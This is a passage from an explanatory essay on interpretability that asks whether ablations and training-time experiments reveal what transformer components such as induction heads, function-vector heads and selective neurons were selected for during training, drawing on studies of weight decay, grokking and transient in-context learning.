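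Percentages from one group of networks may not apply to another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that four fine-tuning runs encoded training order in roughly the same direction of activation space, which suggests that a test calibrated on one run might work on another. But all four runs started from the same pretrained model, and the researchers suspect that the directions wouldn't match in models trained from scratch on different data. Estimates from small arithmetic models are even less likely to carry over to a large language model. Until someone makes comparable estimates for language models, we can use figures like 80% and 40% to illustrate how to reason about an ablation, but not to draw numerical conclusions.

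### Can complexity show selection?

Another argument starts from the circuit the researcher has found instead of from percentages. An induction head and its partner in an earlier layer have to fit together precisely, and the pair does its job well. Such an arrangement seems very unlikely to arise unless training favoured it. Millikan uses the same reasoning in her reply to the case of the accidental double.

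Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how much transformers can do when their attention heads are untrained. They froze the attention and MLP layers at random weights and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final numbers into predictions. One of their tasks resembles what induction heads do. The model receives a list of markers, each followed by a value, then one of the markers again, and has to produce the value that followed it.

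| Two-layer transformer | Accuracy on the marker task |
|---|---|
| Random layers, width 1,024 | 100% |
| Random layers, width 16 | 7.5% |
| Fully trained, width 16 | 12.0% |
| Fully trained, width 1,024 | 100% |

Wide networks, which keep many numbers for each token, also scored 100% with random layers at modular addition, ordinary addition and checking whether brackets balance. On the marker task, Zhong and Andreas saw attention patterns like those of induction heads. A head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second linked the repeated marker to the right value. Training never changed either head, so neither has a selected-effect function on the working definition, even though together they compute precisely and effectively.

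Training still shaped the computation. Zhong and Andreas explain that it found embeddings that steer the network's activity into a small subspace where the random layers happen to perform the right computation. When they trained only the embeddings, the network still solved the marker task perfectly, but when they trained only the unembedding, it scored 17.7%. So the complexity of the whole is good evidence that training shaped something in the network, but not that it shaped the heads an ablation would pick out.

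Networks with random inner layers do poorly at some tasks. In a test of memorising arbitrary facts, a transformer with random inner layers learned under 5% of them, while a fully trained one learned about 80%. Networks with random layers could also write grammatical stories, but these made little sense. Selection of the heads themselves therefore explains mechanisms that need a lot of stored information better than it explains simple lookup and arithmetic.

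Training adjusts every layer of an ordinary network, so a precise mechanism has very probably been strengthened for some reason. The complexity argument can't show what that reason was. For example, the induction heads in GPT-2 small help choose between "Mary" and "John" and also copy repeated phrases. Their intricacy supports the claim that training selected them for something, but it is the same in both uses, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

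### What weight decay can reveal

Weight decay offers a better way to infer history from finished weights, because it shrinks a component's weights unless something keeps them large. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of one component, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $L$ is the ordinary training loss. Suppose that training continues until it reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the total is zero:

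$$\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\theta = 0$$

Multiplying each weight's equation by that weight and adding them up gives

$$\theta \cdot \nabla L(\theta) = -\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The left side is the rate at which the training loss changes as we scale up all the component's weights by the same factor. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 4$, the rate is $-0.4$, so making the component 1% larger would lower the training loss by about 0.004. The penalty would rise by the same amount, which is why training leaves the component as it is.

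At a stationary point, then, the gradient of the training loss must be pushing the weights of any component with nonzero weights away from zero. If the component made no difference to the loss, nothing would balance weight decay, and its weights would have shrunk to zero. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves a result of this kind for simple networks, where weight decay shrinks the weights attached to irrelevant inputs exponentially towards zero.

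A component with a single weight makes the balance easier to see. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) analyses the loss $\frac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$, which is lowest at $w = c$. With weight decay, gradient descent settles at

$$\bar{w} = \frac{ac}{a+\lambda}$$

If $a = 0.4$, $c = 2.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight stops at 2 instead of 2.5. The slope of the loss there is $0.4 \times (2 - 2.5) = -0.2$, and multiplying it by the weight gives $-0.4$, as in the first example.

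The weight settles at 2 wherever it starts, so its final value shows that the loss is holding it there. It doesn't show where the weight started, or whether earlier training had given it a different value for some other purpose. A slope like this is therefore evidence of recent maintenance, the kind of selection that matters on the modern-history theory.

How recent depends on the training settings. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that, with the popular training method AdamW, the weights are a moving average of past updates in which recent updates count most. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), the average covers roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which language-model developers typically set to 0.1. If the step size is 0.001, the average covers 10,000 steps, and an update from 30,000 steps ago counts about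 5% as much as a new one. But developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training. At 0.00001, the average covers a million steps, so a component that loses its use late in training may survive almost intact.

The slope shows what would happen if the component were slightly larger, whereas ablation removes it completely. In the single-weight example, the slope predicts that removing the weight would raise the loss by 0.4, but setting it to zero raises the loss by 1.2, because the slope gets steeper as the weight approaches zero. In a real network, the two measurements can even disagree about whether a component helps, since enlarging it slightly might lower the loss even though removing it would also lower the loss.

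### When the slope misleads

The calculation assumes that training has reached a stationary point, but language model training usually stops well before one. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports a run of a 120-million-parameter model in which the size of the gradient more than doubled towards the end. The weights stop moving because developers reduce the step size, even though the effects of the loss and weight decay don't balance. A researcher can still measure the slope in such a model to see how the loss would change the component in the next small step. But the component's size no longer shows that the loss was maintaining it, because weight decay may not have had time to remove it.

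AdamW also changes the equation. It divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, and applies the decay separately:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat{u}_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

where $\hat{u}_t$ is the rescaled gradient. If the weights stop changing, then $\hat{u} = -\lambda\theta$. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a gradient's sign, so enlarging the component would still lower the loss. But the rate is no longer $-\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and a researcher can't get it from the weights alone.

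Random variation between batches can also keep a useless weight from settling at zero. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) separates these forces in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. While the weights were growing, the learning signal supplied 88–94% of the upward pull and noise contributed little. In the last phase, decay outweighed both, another sign that the forces don't balance when training ends.

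Normalisation layers cause a different problem, because they rescale whatever they receive to a standard size. If a group of weights feeds directly into one, making all of those weights 1% larger changes nothing, so the slope is zero however useful the weights are. They don't shrink to zero either. Each gradient step is at right angles to the weights, which makes them slightly longer, and decay makes them shorter again. With plain gradient descent, the step adds $\eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ to the squared length and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. These balance when

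$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

which is the steady ratio that *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) gives. The size of such weights depends on the training settings and the size of the gradients, so it is no evidence that the loss favoured what the weights do. An attention head in a standard transformer is less affected, because the network adds the head's output to those of many other components before rescaling the total.

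The researcher also has to know which loss to measure. For a model that has only been pretrained, the loss on a broad sample of text is a reasonable substitute for the training loss. If developers later trained the model on human preferences, the last updates to its weights were based on a reward that outsiders usually can't reproduce. A head might then have a positive slope on ordinary text, meaning that enlarging it would raise the loss there, even though training on the reward was maintaining it.

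Someone who does have the training data can go further and ask which examples were supporting a component. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, proved a more detailed version of the slope equation for any weight matrix $W$ in a network. It leads to

$$-\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)\cdot\nabla_h \ell_i$$

where $h(x_i)$ is what the matrix receives on training example $i$, and $\nabla_h \ell_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to this input. In their experiments with five-layer image classifiers, the two sides of the full theorem were highly correlated once training had converged.

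The sum gives each example a share of the support. If the total is $-0.4$ and passages with repeated phrases contribute $-0.35$ of it, then most of the support for the component came from text of that kind. An older method, representer points, uses the same condition to divide a model's prediction among its training examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that this method requires training the final layer further with a penalty, which produces a slightly different model, and that a stationary point is harder to reach in the lower layers. Most attention heads are in those lower layers. A researcher with only the finished weights also lacks the training examples to divide the support among.

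## When do a mechanism's present role and its training history differ?

A researcher who has checkpoints or can retrain the network can compare what a component does at the end of training with what it did earlier. Few studies allow that comparison, and most of those were designed to answer other questions. Selected effects rarely come up in them, so classifying their results as vestiges, co-opted parts or something else takes some interpretation, and in several cases more than one label fits.

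### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of picture, such as dogs, than to the others. A common measure of this class selectivity compares a neuron's average response to its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average response to the remaining classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

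A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1. A neuron whose average response is 3 to dogs and 1 to everything else scores 0.5.

Earlier studies had found that ablating selective neurons often does little harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that these ablations couldn't show whether networks need to learn selectivity, because an ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned with it in place. So they changed the training, adding a penalty on average selectivity to the loss.

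In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Accuracy fell substantially only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In ResNet20, reducing selectivity to a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by about 2%. A further check confirmed that the networks hadn't simply moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

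These results make selectivity look like a by-product. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, asked why networks learn it at all. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it then fell quickly for a few epochs, though never to zero. It stayed high in the last layers, as one would expect so close to the output.

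They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty applied from the beginning reduced accuracy, which still hadn't recovered after 60 epochs with the penalty on. When the same penalty began after one to five epochs, accuracy was almost normal. Consistent with this, ablating the most selective neurons at successive checkpoints did more damage in the first few epochs than later, although the difference was less clear in one of the three groups of layers.

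Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are a "vestige" of early training. Removing these neurons from the finished network did less damage than removing neurons at random, so someone who had run only that ablation would have placed them in the last cell of the table, with neither a causal-role nor a selected-effect function.

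### How good is the case for a vestige?

The best evidence that selectivity was not a side effect throughout training is that suppressing it with the penalty in the first epoch did more harm than suppressing it later.

Ranadive and colleagues also tried *increasing* selectivity in the first few epochs, and that hurt performance too. Both increasing and decreasing selectivity made the networks predict a few classes too often early on. Ranadive and colleagues infer that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity. But networks might be fragile at the start of training, so that a strong penalty disrupts them whatever property it targets. Testing an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would help to tell these explanations apart.

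Two other results cast doubt on the claim that early selectivity is critical. In the early and middle layers, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones at every epoch, including the first. When the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20. These results make it less obvious that selectivity made a large contribution for which it could be selected, but they don't rule out selection, since a part can be selected for a modest and replaceable contribution.

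It is also unclear what the early selectivity contributed. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that a new network behaves almost like a single linear calculation, so later layers can use class signals from early layers as a crude shortcut to the answer. They found that early and late layers had unusually similar activity in the first epochs, which fits this idea but doesn't test it. The curves of selectivity over time are averages over many neurons, so they don't show whether the same neurons are selective in the first epoch and at the end. If they aren't, the selectivity in the finished network isn't left over from the first epoch.

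The best available interpretation is still that the selective neurons are vestiges, but it is based on older results from one family of image classifiers. In some networks, selective neurons do have a present role. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that disabling 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected how well an audio model classified music by genre, while disabling random neurons had no impact.

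### From copying heads to task heads

A good language model continues "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. This is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. Other researchers later found function-vector heads, a different kind whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

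Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

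Attention heads that score high as induction heads tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads too, and this overlap had misled earlier ablation studies. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads hurt it badly. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more on Olsson and colleagues' measure of how much a model improves with more preceding text, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

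Later ablations also show that the present role of induction heads depends heavily on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to guessing on artificial sequences. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares three 3-billion-parameter models and finds that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all of them. Removing induction heads did more harm at later token positions in the text, and in two of the models it eventually did more harm than removing function-vector heads.

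Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight training checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had started with induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

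Ablating such a head at the end of training would show that it helps the model carry out the task in the examples, but would give no evidence that it had once copied text.

### Co-option or continued selection?

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that a head learns induction, the simpler mechanism, then replaces it with the more effective function-vector mechanism. The second is that the heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first because function-vector heads with low induction scores are still very important for few-shot learning, which would be hard to explain if few-shot learning depended on the combination. They acknowledge that the first conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

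If the first conjecture is right, these heads are co-opted only in their origin. Their function-vector scores kept rising from around step 16,000 to the end of training. If the scores rose because the new role lowered the loss, then training also selected the heads for that role, much as natural selection came to favour feathers for flight. By the final checkpoint, their present role in the task would match a role they were selected for, and copying would be only a former function.

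Another possibility is that training selected the heads for a single effect throughout. Copying what came next and working out a task both require a head to look back at earlier items and use what followed them. The two scores may measure early and late forms of some general operation like this. Eight checkpoints can show the order in which the scores changed, but not which effect was responsible for the change.

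Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with a loss that ignored the tokens an induction head could have predicted (about 32% of all tokens), so the second model got no direct benefit from copying. They compared the models on few-shot tasks whose answers, like the one in the Cairo example, can't be worked out by copying.

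| | Normal training | Copying left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that strongly match repeated tokens (score above 80%) | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying (93.5%), so the choice of tokens mattered. Function-vector heads still developed without the reward for copying and still contributed to few-shot learning. The main comparison used one random seed, and accuracy was low in both models, but two more seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

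This is strong evidence that models can develop function-vector heads without first having a full set of induction heads. It doesn't refute co-option in normally trained models, where function-vector heads may still have started as induction heads.

The same experiments may show a by-product. Some heads in the second model still attended to the token after an earlier match, although training did not reward copying. Şahin and colleagues suspected that these heads were using a record of previous tokens that the model had learned for other reasons. To test this, they took a normally trained model at step 5,000, when one layer already recorded previous tokens, and inserted that layer's output into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The rise was small, but training had not adjusted those heads, so their tendency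 to match repeated tokens came from their starting weights.

In the second model, six of the ten heads that matched best made the matching token less likely, compared with two of ten in the normal model. A researcher who looked only at where these heads attend would probably call them induction heads. Ablating them and measuring copying would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show how much of their attention pattern came from the starting weights.

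### A skill that fades

A network can also gain a skill during training and then lose it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth picture to label. The eight examples always included the ninth picture's character, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the examples or memorise it.

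Singh and colleagues tested whether the model was using the examples in each sequence by giving it sequences with new labels, which it could get right only by using those examples. Accuracy on these sequences rose, then declined as training went on, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The skill also faded in models of various depths and when the researchers replaced the pictures with word representations from a language model.

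Someone who had only the finished network would find that it can't learn new labels from examples, and so that no component contributes to that ability. They could easily conclude that training had never favoured such a mechanism.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a transformer with only two layers of attention heads and two labelled examples per sequence. The network began with an ordinary induction circuit. It ended with a hybrid strategy that relies on memorized pairings of characters and labels, but works only if the character's label appears somewhere among the examples.

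During the switch, the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while the second-layer heads, the induction heads proper, hardly changed. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the second half of the network at each checkpoint with its final version. After an initial phase, the network's behaviour still followed its original course. When they instead fixed the first half at a given checkpoint, the behaviour stopped changing.

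The second-layer heads are the clearest case of co-option among these studies. They were part of a mechanism that read labels from examples, and they now serve one that depends on memorised pairings. Described more narrowly, though, they have always done the same thing, which is to find a label among the examples and copy it to the output. The researchers also found that the first strategy could emerge quickly only because the hybrid strategy was slowly developing at the same time and needed the same heads. If so, training was selecting these heads for copying labels because this served both strategies, and their present role in copying labels matches their training history.

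Ablating the finished network would reveal the copying, but it would give a misleading impression of the first layer. The network normally scored 98.7% on sequences designed to test the hybrid strategy. When the researchers removed the first layer's influence on the signals that determine where second-layer heads attend, accuracy fell to 57.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A one-layer model can learn the hybrid strategy, so this drop does not show that the strategy needs two layers. This network relies on its first layer because the hybrid formed from parts shared with an induction circuit.

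### Was the lost skill ever selected for?

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the same kind of rise and fall differently. It considers models that train on a limited set of tasks and are later given new ones. Memorising the training tasks lowers the training loss the most. A partly trained model has only a rough version of this memorised solution, which happens to be close to one that works for any task. With more training, the model memorises more accurately and gets worse at new tasks.

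On this account, success at new tasks is a by-product of an early stage of memorising. Singh and colleagues' experiments allow a similar conclusion even if their own explanation is right. Reading labels from the examples lowered the loss, so training could select heads for it. But new labels never appeared in training, so the network's ability to handle them could not have lowered the loss and was a side effect of how the heads read labels.

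### Memorising machinery that training removes

Grokking is roughly the reverse process. A network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns a rule that also works on new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums.

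"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" shows that the finished network adds by using sine and cosine waves of a few particular frequencies. This made it possible to measure that rule and memorisation separately at every checkpoint. Once those frequencies were removed from the output, any remaining success on the training sums had to come from memorisation. Keeping only those frequencies showed how well the rule worked by itself.

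The network memorised first. The rule then developed gradually alongside the memorising machinery, but this hardly showed in the network's performance on new sums. In a final phase, which Nanda and colleagues call clean-up, weight decay removed the memorising machinery, and performance on new sums improved sharply.

Ablating the finished network would correctly identify the rule as an ordinary case, a mechanism that training built because it lowered the loss and that still lowers it. But ablation would miss the memorising mechanism that training also built, because that mechanism is no longer in the network, and it doesn't count as a vestige because a vestige has to persist.

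Whether an outdated mechanism persists depends partly on how strongly training shrinks unused weights. When Singh, Chan and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the network seemed to keep its ability to learn from examples, which otherwise faded. This shows that pressure against large weights can preserve a general solution as well as help to produce one.

Language models also replace parts during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Features are directions in activation space that often have a recognisable meaning. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. But in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" rather than "desk", three different features made the largest contribution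 to the right verb at different points in training.

An ablation at the end of training would identify whichever feature matters most by then. A feature that mattered most earlier but survives without contributing anything would be a good candidate for a vestige. But Ge and colleagues estimated the contributions from gradients, so someone would still have to ablate that feature at several checkpoints to support the claim that it is a vestige.

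### Old parts in new tasks

A single circuit often serves several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the names task about Mary and John with one in which GPT-2 medium reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. Adjusting four heads to behave more as they do in the names task raised accuracy on the colours task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

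This shows a lot about what the heads do now, but little about their history. Calling them co-opted would require evidence that one use came first. Training may well have selected them for something more general, such as choosing which of several earlier words to repeat, with names and colours as two examples.

Researchers can compare a model's mechanisms before and after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it keep track of which object is in which box. Some of the fine-tuned models, including ones trained on arithmetic, were better at this than the original. Largely the same circuit performed the task in all of the models, and in much the same way. The improvement came mainly from components of this circuit becoming better at using information about an object's position.

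If a researcher had only an arithmetic-tuned model and ablated this circuit, the model would no longer track the objects in the boxes. The circuit was already there after pretraining, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning had built it. It would be almost as hasty to say that fine-tuning had improved the circuit *for* tracking objects, because the arithmetic examples weren't about objects in boxes. The better tracking may be a by-product of changes that helped with arithmetic.

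A mechanism can also have a different history from the heads that carry it out. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a 2024 study in which Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training in models of several sizes. A model's overall method for a task tended to stay the same, even when different heads took over parts of it. In such a model, training may have maintained a mechanism for most of the run, although some of the heads an ablation now identifies joined it only recently.

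## Which experiments during training can test a claim about selection?

Besides studying present anatomy, biologists have two main ways to find out what selection favoured. They can compare lineages. Many unrelated animals that moved into dark caves have lost their eyes, which suggests that their relatives on the surface keep theirs because sight is useful. They can also watch evolution in the laboratory. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving separately and has frozen samples along the way, so researchers can revive an ancestor and let it evolve again, but the revived population undergoes new random mutations. A developer, by contrast, can rerun a network's training from the same starting weights, with the same text in the same order, and change only one thing.

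On the working definition, training selected a head for copying only if it strengthened or protected the head because copying lowered the loss. Ablations at saved checkpoints can test whether the head copied and whether copying lowered the loss, but they can't show why the weights changed. Finding that out usually requires altering the training.

### Watching a mechanism and an ability appear together

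The easiest design to carry out doesn't change training. Researchers save many checkpoints, measure a mechanism and an ability at each one, and check whether the two appear together. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads and in-context learning. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, their models' loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. By 5 billion tokens the gap was roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, while one-layer models, which can't form them, never developed much in-context learning.

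In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models also became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would cause exactly this mistake, so it is more specific evidence than two curves rising at the same time.

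Two things that appear together may have a common cause. The network might learn at this point to pass information between layers, which would make possible both induction heads and several other ways of using earlier text. The curves would then rise together even if the heads contributed little. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the step size or weight decay that could explain the timing, and some small models changed in the same way when trained on a different dataset. But all the other models saw the same tokens in the same order. The ablations in the smaller models answer part of the objection by showing that the heads were contributing, but they don't show why training strengthened them.

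Finer measurements don't remove this difficulty. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed each head of a two-layer model through training. At each checkpoint they varied one head's weights slightly at random and measured how much the loss rose, either on general text or on computer code. By the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same score on general text, but one scored clearly higher on code. Ablating that head did the most damage to repeated patterns full of punctuation and special characters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say only that code may have influenced the head significantly. They are right to be cautious, because the score measures how much the network's success on code depends on the head at that checkpoint, and a head formed through training on other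 text could also come to matter for code.

Olsson and colleagues went a step further and changed the architecture. In an attention head, every position offers a list of numbers, its key, for later positions to match against. They let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is learned during training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a proportion between 0 and 1. A position's key can now carry information about the previous token without an earlier head, so one layer is enough for an induction head. As expected, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and earlier in training than usual in deeper ones.

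A common cause unrelated to previous tokens can't easily explain that shift. But the change also helps any other mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the heads may be only part of the explanation. The experiment made the heads easier to build without changing their benefits, so it provides little evidence about which benefit training was responding to.

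### Suppressing a mechanism at different times

Researchers can also leave the architecture alone and add a term to the loss that discourages a particular mechanism, as Leavitt and Morcos did for class selectivity. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this for syntactic attention in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Syntactic attention occurs when some of BERT's heads link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link it to "builds". In normal training, syntactic attention appears abruptly, and the model's grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. But when Chen and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds, the runs with more syntactic attention did not have better language abilities.

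They trained new models with the loss

$$L(x) = L_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, so guessing would score 0.50. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

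| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppression throughout training worsened both measures. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar, which is a somewhat stronger claim than these averages support. The suppressed models still did far better than chance, and the gap of 0.07 is only about twice its standard error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar.

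The results depended heavily on when the penalty was lifted. Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps did no harm and slightly lowered the loss, although that advantage faded in longer runs. If the penalty was still on at around 6,000 steps, the models began to learn a different strategy. Chen and colleagues got their worst models when they lifted the penalty during this change. When they lifted it even later, the sharp rise in syntactic attention did not occur.

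This design avoids a problem that Chen and colleagues point out with ablating finished networks. A part may lose its use after other parts have learned to cancel its output. If someone then removes it, the other parts still cancel a signal that is no longer there, and performance falls, so the part looks important even though the network gains nothing from having it. When a penalty keeps the part from forming, the other parts have no output to learn to cancel.

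The penalty, however, discourages heads from attending to grammatically related words for any reason, and these words are often close by and informative in other ways. To rule out this confound, an experimenter would need a second penalty on attention between unrelated words at similar distances. The higher loss under suppression shows that syntactic attention helped reduce the loss, but not that it did so through grammar. Promoting syntactic attention beyond its natural level made the loss much worse without changing the grammar score, so the attention it displaced was presumably useful for other things.

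### Supplying the missing parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did the reverse and gave a network parts of a mechanism before it had learned them. Their two-layer transformer was given two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third, which matched one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The network chose between the two labels at random for a long time, then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

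To find out what had held it back, they used a technique they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced certain activations with the values a finished mechanism would produce, while gradient descent trained everything else.

| What they supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the learning went |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole mechanism | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
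| The work of the previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper change, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to smooth improvement |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth improvement from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three processes have to develop together, and that the sudden change comes from their interaction. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the output is a product. With one number for each process, its loss would be

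$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

and gradient descent would push $a$ upwards with a force of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers are 0.1, the force is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or ninety times as strong. Each part gets almost no encouragement until the others partly work.

Early in training, a previous-token head's contribution to copying can strengthen it very little, because the model hardly copies yet. If the head grows quickly at that stage, something else is probably strengthening it, such as its own usefulness for predicting common phrases. Training could select it for copying only later. A claim about what a head was selected for may therefore be true of only part of training.

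The same experiments also revealed a contribution during training that ablating the finished network does not detect. In the finished network, removing any second-layer head except the strongest made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered performance by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every head could learn the task alone, but the sudden improvement came later than it did with all eight. The additional heads had apparently made learning faster, although the finished network hardly needed them.

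Clamping can show which missing part was delaying the others. It couldn't reveal much about the purpose of the whole mechanism here, because the network had only one good way to lower its loss on this task. In ordinary text, by contrast, an induction head can help in many ways at once.

### Changing the training text

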